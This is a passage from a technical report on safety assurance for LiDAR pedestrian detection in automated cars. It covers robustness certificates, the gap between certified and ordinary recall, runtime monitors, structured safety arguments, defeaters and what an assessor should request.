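The same property causes needless braking. On a long, empty street, pulses aimed just below the horizontal may hit nothing within range and also leave a hole. With a sensor 2 m above the road and a range of 100 m, the highest pulse that still reaches the road is 1.24 m above it at a point 38 m ahead. The monitor could require evidence only below that height, which would cover a pedestrian standing on the road but not the raised bed of a lorry.

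The limit on the gap between neighbouring points involves a similar compromise. With pulses 0.2° apart, neighbouring points are 13 cm apart at 38 m. A limit of 30 cm would allow the software to drop one snowflake between two good points, but not two in a row. A limit of 40 cm would allow it to drop two, but a child 30 cm wide could then stand in the gap.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the main software can trigger an intervention when the road is clear, and that a paper bag can look the same as a rock. They do not measure how often either happens. The example requirement allows one false track that causes hard braking every 100 hours. At 10 checks a second, that is one failure in 3.6 million checks if every failed check makes the car brake hard. The monitor also checks only the lane ahead, so it would not detect a child running towards the lane from the pavement.

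### The guarantees and the requirement

The two geometric approaches come closest to covering the required object and range, because they treat a pedestrian as any obstacle of sufficient size. COMMIT's guarantee is closest to the required form, because it certifies a neural detector's score and box.

| Source | Object and range | Conditions | Guaranteed property | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
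| Requirement for the example car | Pedestrians, including people lying down; 97% recall at 35–45 m, 99% below 35 m | Dry and wet town streets | Detection at most 0.5 m too far away | One false track with hard braking per 100 hours |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Isolated objects, no range | Rotation, for example up to 60° | Correct class, for 95.7% of point clouds | Not applicable |
| Huang and colleagues, CLOCs | Simulated car, 10–15 m | Change of distance only | Score above 0.8 in 61% of scenarios, IoU above 0.5 in 48%, at 95% confidence | No limit |
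| Taylor and colleagues | Objects in camera images, no range | Same weather or lighting as in calibration | At most 20% missed on average | 1.6 to 117 per image |
| Patel and Jung | Cars in real LiDAR data | Same condition as in calibration | No limit on misses | Limited, but with too few sequences to show it |
| Bansal and colleagues, Depth Clustering | Obstacles above about 0.5 m, from 6.7 to 75 m | Clear air, sufficient reflection | Separation of obstacle from road | No rate given |
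| Bansal and colleagues, Perception Simplex | Stationary obstacles above 0.75 m, about 21 m | As above, and below 64 km/h | Car stops in time if the network misses the obstacle | Some extra braking, no rate given |
| Jackson and colleagues | Obstacles larger than the permitted gaps, within the stopping distance | Enough returns from beyond the stopping distance | Car continues only if the lane is clear | No rate given |

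## How much weight a per-frame certificate can carry

Suppose a developer has produced a set of certificates for pedestrians in LiDAR frames, which the published work lacks. The test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, each in one frame, at 30 to 40 m from the sensor. The detector finds 960 of them, and the developer certifies 820. The perturbation set is the loss of any of the pedestrian's laser returns, up to a fifth of the total. An adult at that distance reflects roughly 22 to 39 pulses, so the set allows for the loss of four to seven.

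### Certified recall and ordinary recall

The detector's ordinary recall is 96%, and its certified recall, which counts only the pedestrians with a certificate, is 82%. Let $D_i(x')$ be 1 if the detector finds pedestrian $i$ in frame $x'$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ pedestrians in recorded frames $x_i$ with perturbation sets $S(x_i)$,

$$\text{certified recall} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} D_i(x') \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(x_i) = \text{recall}.$$

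Worst-case recall is the share of pedestrians the detector would still find if every frame underwent the most harmful change in the set. It can't exceed ordinary recall, because the set includes the unchanged frame. Certified recall may be lower still, because some proofs fail even where the detector is robust.

In the example, the two figures differ by 140 pedestrians. The detector finds them, but the developer has no proof that it would keep finding them. An attack can settle some of these cases. If it makes the detector miss 90 of the 140, worst-case recall is between 82% and 87%, and the other 50 cases remain unresolved.

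Both sides of the inequality must describe the same detector. If the developer certified a smoothed detector, the 96% must also be measured on the smoothed detector, even if the plain network inside it finds 975 of the 1,000.

Better detectors tend to have better certified recall. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) presents a defence for image detectors against patches that hide objects. Its certified recall rose with its ordinary recall, and the gap between them stayed about the same. If that held for LiDAR, ordinary improvements to the detector would also raise certified recall.

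Either figure can serve as the per-frame miss rate in the linking argument. The example car has seven frames between 45 and 35 m to confirm a pedestrian, and three misses are enough to prevent that. The table applies the two miss rates to those frames, as if the detector did equally well 5 m farther away. It uses the 99% confidence formula from the stopped-car example and assumes, optimistically, that misses are independent.

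| | Ordinary recall | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians counted as found | 960 | 820 |
| Miss rate in the test | 4% | 18% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 5.6% | 21% |
| Chance of three or more misses in seven frames | 0.5% | 17% |
| Conditions covered | Those in the recordings | The same, with up to a fifth of the returns missing |

Replacing the ordinary figure with the certified one makes the calculated risk about 30 times higher. The certificate extends the claim to more conditions but weakens the claim about the miss rate. If the developer can record enough pedestrians in the rain, measuring recall on those recordings will usually give a more useful number. A certificate is more valuable for changes that are hard to record, such as those an attacker might choose.

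### From test frames to the streets

The 820 certificates are proofs, or close to it, but "82% of pedestrians on our streets" is a statistical estimate. If the 1,000 pedestrians are an independent random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If they are instead 100 people recorded ten times each, and the result depends only on the person, the margin is 7.5 points.

Overall certified recall also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose it is 85% on dry streets and 55% on wet ones, and a tenth of the test frames are wet. The overall figure is then 82%. In a town where the streets are wet 30% of the time, it would be 76%, although every certificate is still valid.

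*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch, 2020) lists further ways in which test data can mislead. For example, one vehicle variant may carry the sensor at a different angle, and streets change after the test. Frames from one recording may also end up in both the training set and the test set. The network may then be unusually stable on scenes it has practically seen before, which would make certified recall too high.

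They also point out that a random sample will contain very few rare, dangerous situations, but if a developer adds more by hand, the sample is no longer random and the overall percentage loses its meaning. Staged cases, such as people lying on the road, are better put in a separate test with its own result.

To complete this inference, the developer needs evidence that the certificates do not provide. The developer needs a sampling plan that covers the ODD, with training and test recordings from different places. The weights must come from measurements of how often each condition occurs. The developer should calculate the margin of error from the number of people or encounters and, after release, check new recordings for signs that the streets have changed.

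### From the perturbation set to the causes of misses

A perturbation set is useful for the risk argument if it contains the changes that make the detector miss people. Researchers have learned a good deal about these changes by attacking detectors.

Chandorkar and colleagues attacked two older LiDAR detectors and two recent ones. Shifting points by small, carefully chosen amounts was the most effective attack on average, succeeding against about 70% of the objects the detectors had found in the original frames. Attacks that added or removed points succeeded against roughly half. Most of the resulting errors were missed objects. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were generally affected more than cars, and being within 20 m of the sensor gave little protection against attacks that shifted points.

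The detectors that divide space into small cubes were most sensitive to shifted points, while those that use vertical columns were less sensitive to shifts but vulnerable to added points. A developer therefore can't assume that one perturbation set contains the worst changes for every detector.

These attacks used the network's internal gradients. An attack that used only the detector's output had almost no effect, so Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to such attacks. However, the earlier *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors with increasingly difficult changes that needed no knowledge of the network. All six withstood random points moving in random directions, but none was robust when the points moved towards the centre of the object, which distorts its outline. An attacker with no knowledge of the network can therefore do more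 damage with a simple rule than the failure of one sophisticated attack suggests.

Tests with random noise are a poor guide to a detector's worst-case performance, and worst-case results are a poor guide to how it performs in rain. The studies show that today's detectors depend heavily on the exact shape of a point cloud, so it will be hard to certify them over large sets of perturbations. The studies don't measure how often such perturbations occur on real streets.

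Attack results and certificates should be compared over the same set of objects. Chandorkar and colleagues leave out objects that the detector missed in the original frame. On that basis, the developer in the example has certificates for 820 of 960 pedestrians, or 85%, rather than 82%.

An attack and a certificate can also limit the size of a change differently. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) provides software for running several attacks on any LiDAR detector, including a point-shifting attack that limits how far each point may move. A smoothing certificate of the kind Huang and colleagues computed limits the combined movement of all points, so even a tiny shift of every point can add up to more than the certificate covers.

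The developer should also look at the 40 pedestrians the detector missed. Suppose 18 were partly hidden by parked cars, 9 were carrying or pushing something large, 7 wore clothing that returned few pulses, and 6 were missed for no obvious reason. The certificates cover only pedestrians the detector found, so they explain none of these misses. At most, they suggest that a slight loss of returns would not add many more.

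For a natural cause such as rain, the missing evidence is a measurement of how much it changes the point cloud. If $c$ is certified recall and $u$ is the share of cases in which rain removes more than the set allows, the miss rate in rain is at most

$$(1 - c) + u.$$

With $c = 0.82$ and $u = 0.05$, the limit is 23%. The formula assumes that rain only removes returns. If droplets also cause false returns, those cases count towards $u$, which could then be close to 1.

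### From one frame to an encounter

The share of encounters with enough certified frames depends on how the uncertified frames are distributed. Suppose 82% of frames are certified, every encounter has seven frames, and an encounter counts as certified if at least five of its frames are. If the uncertified frames are scattered at random, 88% of encounters qualify. If they all belong to the same pedestrians, so that each encounter's frames are either all certified or all uncertified, 82% do. If they fall in groups of three, the share can be as low as 58%, and if no encounter has more than two, it is 100%.

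The per-frame figure is compatible with all of these results, so the developer has to certify complete encounters and count them directly. This is worth doing because certificates for successive frames, unlike average miss rates, can be combined without assuming that errors don't persist. If five of the seven frames have certificates and changes to the returns stay within the permitted limits, the detector finds the pedestrian at least five times, whether the changes are independent or the same body part vanishes every time.

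This argument still has gaps. If five certificates each have 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only a 75% probability that all five are correct. At 99.9% each, it guarantees 99.5%. The boxes must also be close enough together for the tracker to join them, so the certificates need to bound position as well as score. Finally, a certified encounter covers only one recorded person on one street. To make claims about other people, the developer needs a representative sample of encounters, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and the other groups in the requirement.

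### From a detection to a stopped car

Even if the detector finds the pedestrian five times, the car will stop only if the detections contain what the tracker and planner need, and some certified properties are too weak to guarantee this. *ObjectSeeker* counts its defence as robust if it detects even a tiny part of an object. That may be a reasonable way to show that a patch has not hidden a person completely, but a box around one shoe could be too far away, or too small for the tracker to match with the next box.

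Chandorkar and colleagues found that when a detector still recognised an object, attacks disturbed the object's estimated heading more than its estimated size or position. A planner may use the heading to predict where a road user will go. A pedestrian on the pavement could have a certified score and position, but an error in the estimated heading could still lead the planner to predict that the person will walk away from the road.

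A developer can avoid this problem by first working out which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a lane-following car and a robot that drives between crop rows. They analysed the controller's code to find the tolerable errors in each situation, then built a simple model of perception that permits the largest range of errors for which the system is provably safe. In a simulator, the real network stayed within that range more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but matched the model poorly in others.

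For the example car, the same procedure would produce the output property that a certificate should prove, such as that the box is placed no more than 0.5 m too far away. The rest of the evidence has to come from a proof or a closed-loop test of the actual tracker, planner and brakes. That proof or test should cover uncertified frames, which the car will also encounter, and count needless braking.

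### Are certificates worth the effort?

The main argument for certificates is coverage. There are 768,212 ways to remove up to six of a pedestrian's 30 laser returns, including removing none. A tester running the network 20 times a second could try them all in about 11 hours. But if the remaining points can also move, even by a millimetre, there are infinitely many variants, and testing can only sample them.

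A proof also still holds when someone invents a better attack. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes certification as a way out of the cycle in which each defence lasts until somebody breaks it. It also argues that, under mild assumptions about the data, a perfectly accurate, robust and certifiable classifier exists in theory. The gap between 96% and 82% is therefore not necessarily permanent, although knowing that such a classifier exists doesn't show how to train one.

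The developer may not need to retrain the detector. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing for object detection, and the later LiDAR certificates build on this method. It works with an existing network of any design, but the car then has to run the smoothed version.

Hsieh and colleagues argue against relying on such local proofs. Neural networks have fragile decision boundaries, so a proof that must exclude every nearby failure gives pessimistic results. A moving vehicle changes position smoothly and gets another frame a moment later, so it can tolerate an occasional error. For the example car, a single missed frame between 45 and 35 m usually makes no difference. Some of the 140 uncertified pedestrians may go undetected only if six particular returns are missing, which might never happen on the road.

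This objection is convincing for rain, but not for an attacker, who has no reason to stop after one frame. It is also weaker for a sensor fault that removes the same returns from every sweep. Such errors persist across frames, and certificates for a sequence of frames cover them as long as they stay within the set.

An alternative to relying on certificates is to design the controller to tolerate these errors. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a method that searches for perception errors leading to unsafe behaviour, adds them to a simple model of perception, and designs a controller that remains safe despite them. The method worked in simulations of lane keeping and automatic braking. But no controller can brake for a pedestrian missing from its input, and this one allows only for errors included in the model, so its safety depends on the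 search having found the important ones.

The most serious objection is that certificates add information only about the 960 pedestrians the detector finds, while much of the risk comes from the 40 it misses and from people unlike anyone in the test set. Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that the certificates in the example cover mild occlusion, since a low wall that hides a pedestrian's shins removes perhaps a fifth of the returns. The developer could extend the certificates to cover the loss of half the returns, but at 40 m that would leave an adult with 11 points, and certified recall would probably collapse.

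Unfamiliar appearance is even harder to cover, because nobody can write a perturbation set that includes every costume, pushchair and piece of furniture. A developer with a limited budget who is addressing natural causes of misses should therefore record more unusual pedestrians before certifying more frames. Recordings cannot replace a proof if the concern is an attacker.

The most ambitious certificate would cover a whole approach at once. Huang and colleagues certified a simulated car at every distance between 10 and 15 m. A similar certificate for a pedestrian at every distance between 45 and 35 m would cover all seven frames in which the example car, at 50 km/h, has to confirm the track, regardless of when the sweeps occur. Unlike an average over frames, it would directly support a claim about an encounter.

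At that speed, a real LiDAR records the pedestrian only every 1.4 m, so the developer would have to simulate the point clouds in between and show that they match real ones. The pedestrian's legs also move as the car approaches, so the certificate would have to cover different poses. With distance steps of 1 cm, 50 poses and 1,000 noisy copies of each frame, certifying one pedestrian would take 50 million passes through the network, or about a month at 20 passes a second. Dividing the work among many processors would make this feasible for a few pedestrians, but not for a large sample. The certificate would also have to cover rain and changes in distance occurring together, which separate certificates for each do not.

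### Certificates at run time

So far, the certificates have come from a test set with labelled pedestrians. A developer could also compute them in the car and have it slow down whenever the detector's output has no certificate, but this is difficult because there are no labels on the road to give the correct answer.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give two definitions that make the difference clear. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, local robustness means that

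$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ near } x.$$

Their definition of the maximal safe radius, the largest change that leaves the network's decision intact, uses a weaker condition:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ near } x.$$

The first condition requires the detector's answer to be correct, while the second requires only that it stay the same. Without a label, a car can check only the second, so it may certify a mistake. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian, and would still miss them after any small change, meets the second condition.

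The invented test set shows how little stability might help. Removing returns rarely makes the detector find a pedestrian it had missed, so suppose 36 of the 40 misses are stable. The detector then gives stable outputs for 856 pedestrians and misses 36 of them (4.2%). It gives unstable outputs for the other 144 and misses only four (2.8%). A car that slowed down only for unstable outputs would do so mostly for pedestrians it had detected.

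With a different detector or perturbation set, stable outputs could be much more reliable than unstable ones. The developer has to measure whether they are, and one published method builds this measurement into the controller's design.

### DeepDECS

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a three-stage method for designing a controller. The controller acts confidently when the network's output is likely to be right and cautiously otherwise.

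1. Run one or more checks on every input in a labelled test set, and divide the inputs into groups according to which checks they pass. Calculate a separate confusion matrix for each group.
2. Put these error rates into a Markov model of the vehicle and its surroundings.
3. Search for controllers that meet the safety requirement and offer the best compromises between safety and other goals, such as travel time.

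In use, the system runs the same checks on each new input. The controller receives the network's prediction and the results of those checks, but never the true state of the world.

Calinescu and colleagues used two checks, which they call verification techniques. One accepts a prediction if the network's confidence, corrected to better match its actual accuracy, is at least 0.8. The other uses GloRo, a method that limits how sharply the network can respond to changes in its input, to prove that no change of size 0.05 or less would alter the predicted class. Only the GloRo check is a certificate in the sense used here, because the confidence threshold proves nothing.

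The results for the confidence check come from applying the method to a simulated robot that has to decide whether another moving object will hit it.

| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 28,843 | 20,157 |
| Real collision courses recognised | 93% | 89% |
| Safe courses recognised | 95% | 50% |

These figures are not evidence for robustness certificates. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since the network still missed 7% of the real collision courses. But the check can help a controller decide when the robot should wait. When the network predicted a safe course, it was wrong 0.7% of the time if the input had passed and 4% of the time if it had failed. These two percentages depend on how common collision courses are, so they would change in a busier setting.

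Predictions that passed the GloRo check were also more often correct than those that failed. For the robot, GloRo alone led to slightly better controllers than the confidence check alone. In a second application, driver-attention monitoring, the confidence check did much better than GloRo. Using both checks improved the results slightly further in each application. The relation between stability and correctness therefore depends on the application, and the evidence for it comes from the labelled test data.

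Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. They assume the error rates are known exactly. With real data, each check divides the test set into smaller groups, and a rate based on the four unstable misses in the pedestrian example would be little better than a guess.

A LiDAR pedestrian detector would be a much harder case. The robot's network receives five numbers that describe the other object's relative position and motion, and it has only two possible outputs. The model also assumes that the robot's sensors have already detected the object, so DeepDECS addresses how to respond to a detected object, while the example car's worst error is to miss the pedestrian entirely. To use the method for misses, the developer would need a check that applies to parts of the road that appear empty.

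Speed is another obstacle. In the driver-monitoring application, running both checks took about 110 ms per prediction on a laptop. That is acceptable for a system with many seconds to react, but the example car receives a new frame every 100 ms, and its detector is far larger.

The software that issues run-time certificates also needs checking. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports two bugs in the implementation by GloRo's developers, and a weakness caused by computer rounding. One bug could make the software certify non-robust inputs if the network had small weights. Someone who supplied the network's starting weights could exploit this even if the user then trained the network for robustness. Anyone basing a safety case on the software would have needed to find the problem, though the finding doesn't show that any DeepDECS result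 is wrong.

Calinescu and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only if the test data represent the ODD. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, show what can happen when they don't. In their example, the robot initially had a modelled 93.5% chance of completing a move without a collision. After conditions changed, the share of collision courses the network missed rose from 5% to 92%, and the chance fell to 78.8%. In longer simulations with a deliberately unrepresentative training set, the unrepaired network led to more collisions than random guessing. Regular retraining and redesign of the controller brought the collision-free share back to about 91%, but for this the system must identify which of its predictions were wrong, and a car that passes an undetected pedestrian without hitting anyone may never detect the mistake.

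*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) describes a different run-time guarantee, which addresses correctness directly. The perception system reports a set of possible states instead of one. Labelled calibration data determine how large the set must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability. A "shield" then permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the set for a stretch of road includes both "empty" and "pedestrian", the car has to slow down.

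This guarantee would cover a stable miss if the new frame comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. That is hard to ensure because the shield changes how the vehicle drives, and therefore what the sensors record. Sometimes no action is acceptable in every possible state, and the system has to hand over control or stop. Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on the aircraft taxiing system, where it reduced the chance of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception. For the example car, the developer would have to collect calibration data with the shield in control and count how often it stops the car on an empty street.

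## Assembling the argument and judging it

A developer who has recall figures, certificates and closed-loop tests still has to connect them to a claim about the car. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which proposes a structure for vehicle safety arguments, separates "global" criteria for acceptable risk from "scenario-based" ones. The developer has to define both kinds, show that the vehicle meets them, and use field evidence to show that it continues to meet them after release. For the example car, a limit on all injuries per million hours would be a global criterion, while the budget of one crash per million hours from late confirmation of a pedestrian is scenario-based.

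Such a criterion can be based on accident statistics, the criteria for comparable systems, or a judgement about whether further risk reduction is feasible, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

### The argument for the example car

The argument below uses the crash budget, the recall targets and the invented test set of 1,000 pedestrians from earlier sections. Each claim has a label, as in a GSN diagram, and a note on whether a certificate supports it alone, with other evidence, or not at all.

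- G1 Vehicle risk: on this town's streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk to people. *(With other evidence)*
    - G2 Pedestrian hazard: late confirmation causes at most one collision with a pedestrian per million hours. *(With other evidence)*
        - G3 Exposure: the car meets a pedestrian who stays in its path at most once every ten hours. Evidence: counts from driving in the town. *(Not touched)*
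        - G4 Confirmation: the tracker confirms the pedestrian before the car is within 35 m, in all but one encounter in 100,000. Evidence: about 300,000 recorded encounters without a failure. *(With other evidence)*
            - G5 Range-dependent recall: the detector finds pedestrians in at least 99.3% of frames at 35–45 m and 99% below 35 m, in every group. Evidence: labelled recordings. *(Not touched)*
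            - G6 Robustness: recall stays above those limits in rain. *(With other evidence)*
                - G7 For 820 of the 1,000 recorded pedestrians, the detector finds the person whichever returns are missing, up to a fifth of them. Evidence: certificates. *(Alone)*
                - G8 Rain removes more than a fifth of a person's returns in at most 5% of cases, and adds no false ones. Evidence: measurements with the car's own LiDAR. *(Not touched)*
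                - G9 The 1,000 pedestrians are representative of people in the town. Evidence: the sampling plan. *(Not touched)*
            - G10 Tracker: five detections in seven frames, each at most 0.5 m too far away, are enough to confirm a pedestrian. Evidence: analysis and tests of the tracker. *(Not touched)*
        - G11 Braking: if the tracker confirms the pedestrian by 35 m, the car stops in time on a wet road. Evidence: closed-loop simulation and track tests with a dummy. *(Not touched)*
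    - G12 Residual risk: the remaining hazards from perception stay within the rest of the budget. *(Not touched)*
        - G13 False tracks cause needless hard braking at most once per 100 hours. Evidence: driving logs. *(Not touched)*
        - G14 Hazards that nobody has identified stay within their allowance. Evidence: the rate at which testing still uncovers new ones. *(Not touched)*

Only G7 rests on certificates alone, and it still assumes that the proof software works and the labels are correct. G7 is a claim about recorded frames, so any claim about the town's streets needs evidence beyond certificates.

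The robustness claim, G6, fails. Given these certificates and rain measurements, the miss rate in rain could be as high as 23%, so the evidence supports a recall of only 77%, but the car needs 99.3%. The certificates also cover pedestrians only at 30 to 40 m, but the car has to confirm them between 45 and 35 m.

Certifying more pedestrians would not be enough to close this gap. Even if the developer certified all 1,000, the 5% of cases with heavier losses would limit the supported recall to 95%. The developer would also have to enlarge the perturbation set until rain exceeded it in fewer than 0.7% of cases, which would make every pedestrian harder to certify.

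If the developer instead supports G6 with recall measured in the rain, the certificates can still support a narrower claim, for example that the detector tolerates a LiDAR fault that deletes up to a fifth of a person's returns. A reviewer can find out what a certificate contributes by removing it from the argument and checking which claims lose support. In the repaired argument, only the claim about the LiDAR fault would lose support.

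### How many encounters the tests need

Suppose the developer takes one frame from each of $n$ independent encounters, all in the same range band, and the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

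To support a claim of 99.9% recall, the developer needs about 3,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss. Certificates do not reduce this number, because each one applies to a pedestrian who is already in the recordings.

By design, a detector whose miss rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing the test, but a much better detector can also fail. Allowing a few misses makes the test longer but less likely to fail a good detector.

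| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. If they plan for no misses, see one, and then extend the test to 4,740 encounters, a bad detector gets a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

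Frames from one encounter aren't independent because they show the same person in the same coat beside the same parked car. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from 429 encounters of seven frames each. If misses depend only on the person, the developer has 429 independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

Between these extremes, $m$ frames from one encounter are worth

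$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames, where $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, seven frames are worth 1.75. A test without any misses can't reveal the correlation, so the safe choice is to set it to 1 and count encounters.

The total grows quickly when the requirement applies to each condition separately. The example requirement has three range bands and four groups of people, which gives 48 combinations across dry and wet roads, by day and by night. A pedestrian who is visible throughout an approach supplies a frame in each of the three bands, so the developer needs 16 sets of 3,000 encounters, or 48,000. To be 95% confident in all 48 results at once requires about 6,900 encounters per set, or 110,000 in total.

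Encounters with rare groups take the longest to collect. If wheelchair users are as rare as in the earlier calculation, 3,000 encounters with them take 75,000 hours of driving, or 75 days for a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day. If 5% of those encounters happen at night on wet roads, collecting 3,000 under those conditions would take the same fleet about four years. These numbers are for 99.9% recall in single frames, but the confirmation claim, G4, needs a hundred times as many encounters.

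Developers stage the rarest cases. Aurora, a US company that builds self-driving trucks, records people lying in various positions on closed test tracks, according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*. Staged encounters raise the same problem of independence, because 3,000 approaches to 30 actors are closer to a sample of 30 people than of 3,000.

### AMLAS and the search for defeaters

The argument from G1 to G14 gives the reasons for considering the car acceptably safe. A confidence argument gives the reasons to trust a particular step or piece of evidence in it. Much of the material for both comes from following AMLAS, the York guidance on machine learning. AMLAS has six stages, each ending in an argument, and calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items. Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, their simulated braking system.

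A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or inadequately supported. The table lists one possible defeater for each stage of SMIRK's argument, based on details that Borg and colleagues disclose.

| AMLAS stage | Main claim for SMIRK | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component's safety requirements come from the hazards of the whole system | The hazard analysis overlooked something; SMIRK's argument assumes that it did not |
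| Requirements | The detailed limits on misses and false alarms follow from those requirements | The inspectors came from the organisations that ran the project |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | The simulator offers only eight pedestrian figures |
| Learning | The developers chose a suitable network and settings | The score used to select the network weighs a miss at 10 m the same as one at 80 m |
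| Verification | The network meets its requirements on data it has never seen | Those data contain only three of the eight figures |
| Deployment | The complete system meets the requirements in operation | Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature |

A certificate would serve as evidence at the verification stage, where AMLAS accepts both testing and formal verification. Borg and colleagues used only testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a network with about 7.5 million parameters. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, verification evidence from DeepCert indicates that the detector keeps its required average precision up to a haze level of 0.5.

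Two defeaters apply to that result. The haze is an image effect that stands in for fog, and the example doesn't include the thickness of fog that corresponds to 0.5. The images were also taken on German roads, with a different camera from the vehicle's. Hawkins justifies using that camera by its comparable performance and identical resolution.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cites the view that searching systematically for defeaters can counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits one's beliefs. Under Assurance 2.0, a method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI, a defeater that nobody has yet refuted or confirmed leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported.

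One defeater for the example car is that raindrops may add false returns. Until this is resolved, the rain measurement (G8) is unsupported, and so are G6, G4, G2 and G1. This rule prevents a developer from averaging one serious doubt with many well-supported claims.

The order in which a team works through defeaters can greatly affect how much work it has to do. Checking that the car runs the certified network takes minutes, and a mismatch could invalidate all 820 certificates, so the team should do this before spending a winter collecting rain measurements.

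*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and potential impact. In the raindrop case, the rationale is that the proof covers only missing returns, and the assumption to test is that light rain produces few false returns. If another 10% of rainy frames contain false returns near the pedestrian, the limit on the miss rate in rain rises from 23% to 33%.

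*Defeater Cards* also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and about numerical confidence scores that give an illusion of rigour. For example, a developer could list 50 easily dismissed doubts and then report resolving 98% of all defeaters. The written reasons for dismissing each doubt are more useful to an assessor than the percentage.

### What SMIRK's tests found

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. By itself, the network produced too many false positives, about half of them pyramids detected as people. SMIRK therefore has an anomaly filter, a second network that reconstructs the image of each detected object. If the reconstruction is poor, the object probably doesn't resemble the training data, and SMIRK rejects the detection.

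| Result on the verification data | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The filter rejected all the pyramids and cubes but increased the miss rate within 50 m about 18-fold. SMIRK also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so an error in one frame can cause it to miss a pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

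Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the paper's results table applies a limit of 3%. With the filter, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The filter also added 2,762 misses over all distances, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of a construction worker, the only man in the verification data. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the woman's rose from 0.11% to 0.13%.

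The images show only a woman in business clothes, a child and the construction worker, so however many images there are, they provide little evidence of how SMIRK would handle other people. If failures depend on appearance, finding none among three randomly chosen people would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

The team tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person 20 m ahead ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. In the other, the person started 15 m ahead, and braking cut the speed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. The same tests of the example car would have to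 check whether it stops.

SMIRK never braked for a cone, pyramid, cube or sphere. These shapes are easy negative examples, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator has none of a real road's clutter unless somebody adds it.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor can find many weaknesses before examining any mathematics. These are the most useful things to request.

1. A digital fingerprint of the certified network's weights, with the versions of the software that prepares the point cloud, applies the score threshold and removes duplicates. All of these should match the car's release record.
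2. The measurements that justify the perturbation set, including the sensor, the weather and the share of cases that fell outside the set.
3. Every frame that failed certification. In the example there are 180, and in 90 of these an attack made the detector miss the pedestrian. If most of the 90 show children, the overall percentage hides a serious problem.
4. Results by range and group, with the number of people and encounters as well as frames.
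5. The assumptions behind the proof, such as how much the point cloud can change between two neighbouring angles, and the evidence for each.
6. A record of who collected the verification data and how often the developers have used it.

The assessor should also choose ten certificates at random and watch the developer recompute them on the release version. The table lists common faults and their signs.

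| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The certified detector is not the one in the car | The fingerprints differ, or the proof is for a smoothed detector and the car runs the network once per frame |
| The proof uses a different score threshold | The certificates use 0.3 and the release settings 0.5 |
| The developer chose the perturbation set to suit the proof | The limit is a round number with no measurement behind it, or it shrank between drafts |
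| The percentage leaves out missed pedestrians | The report gives certified frames as a share of detected people, such as 820 of 960 |
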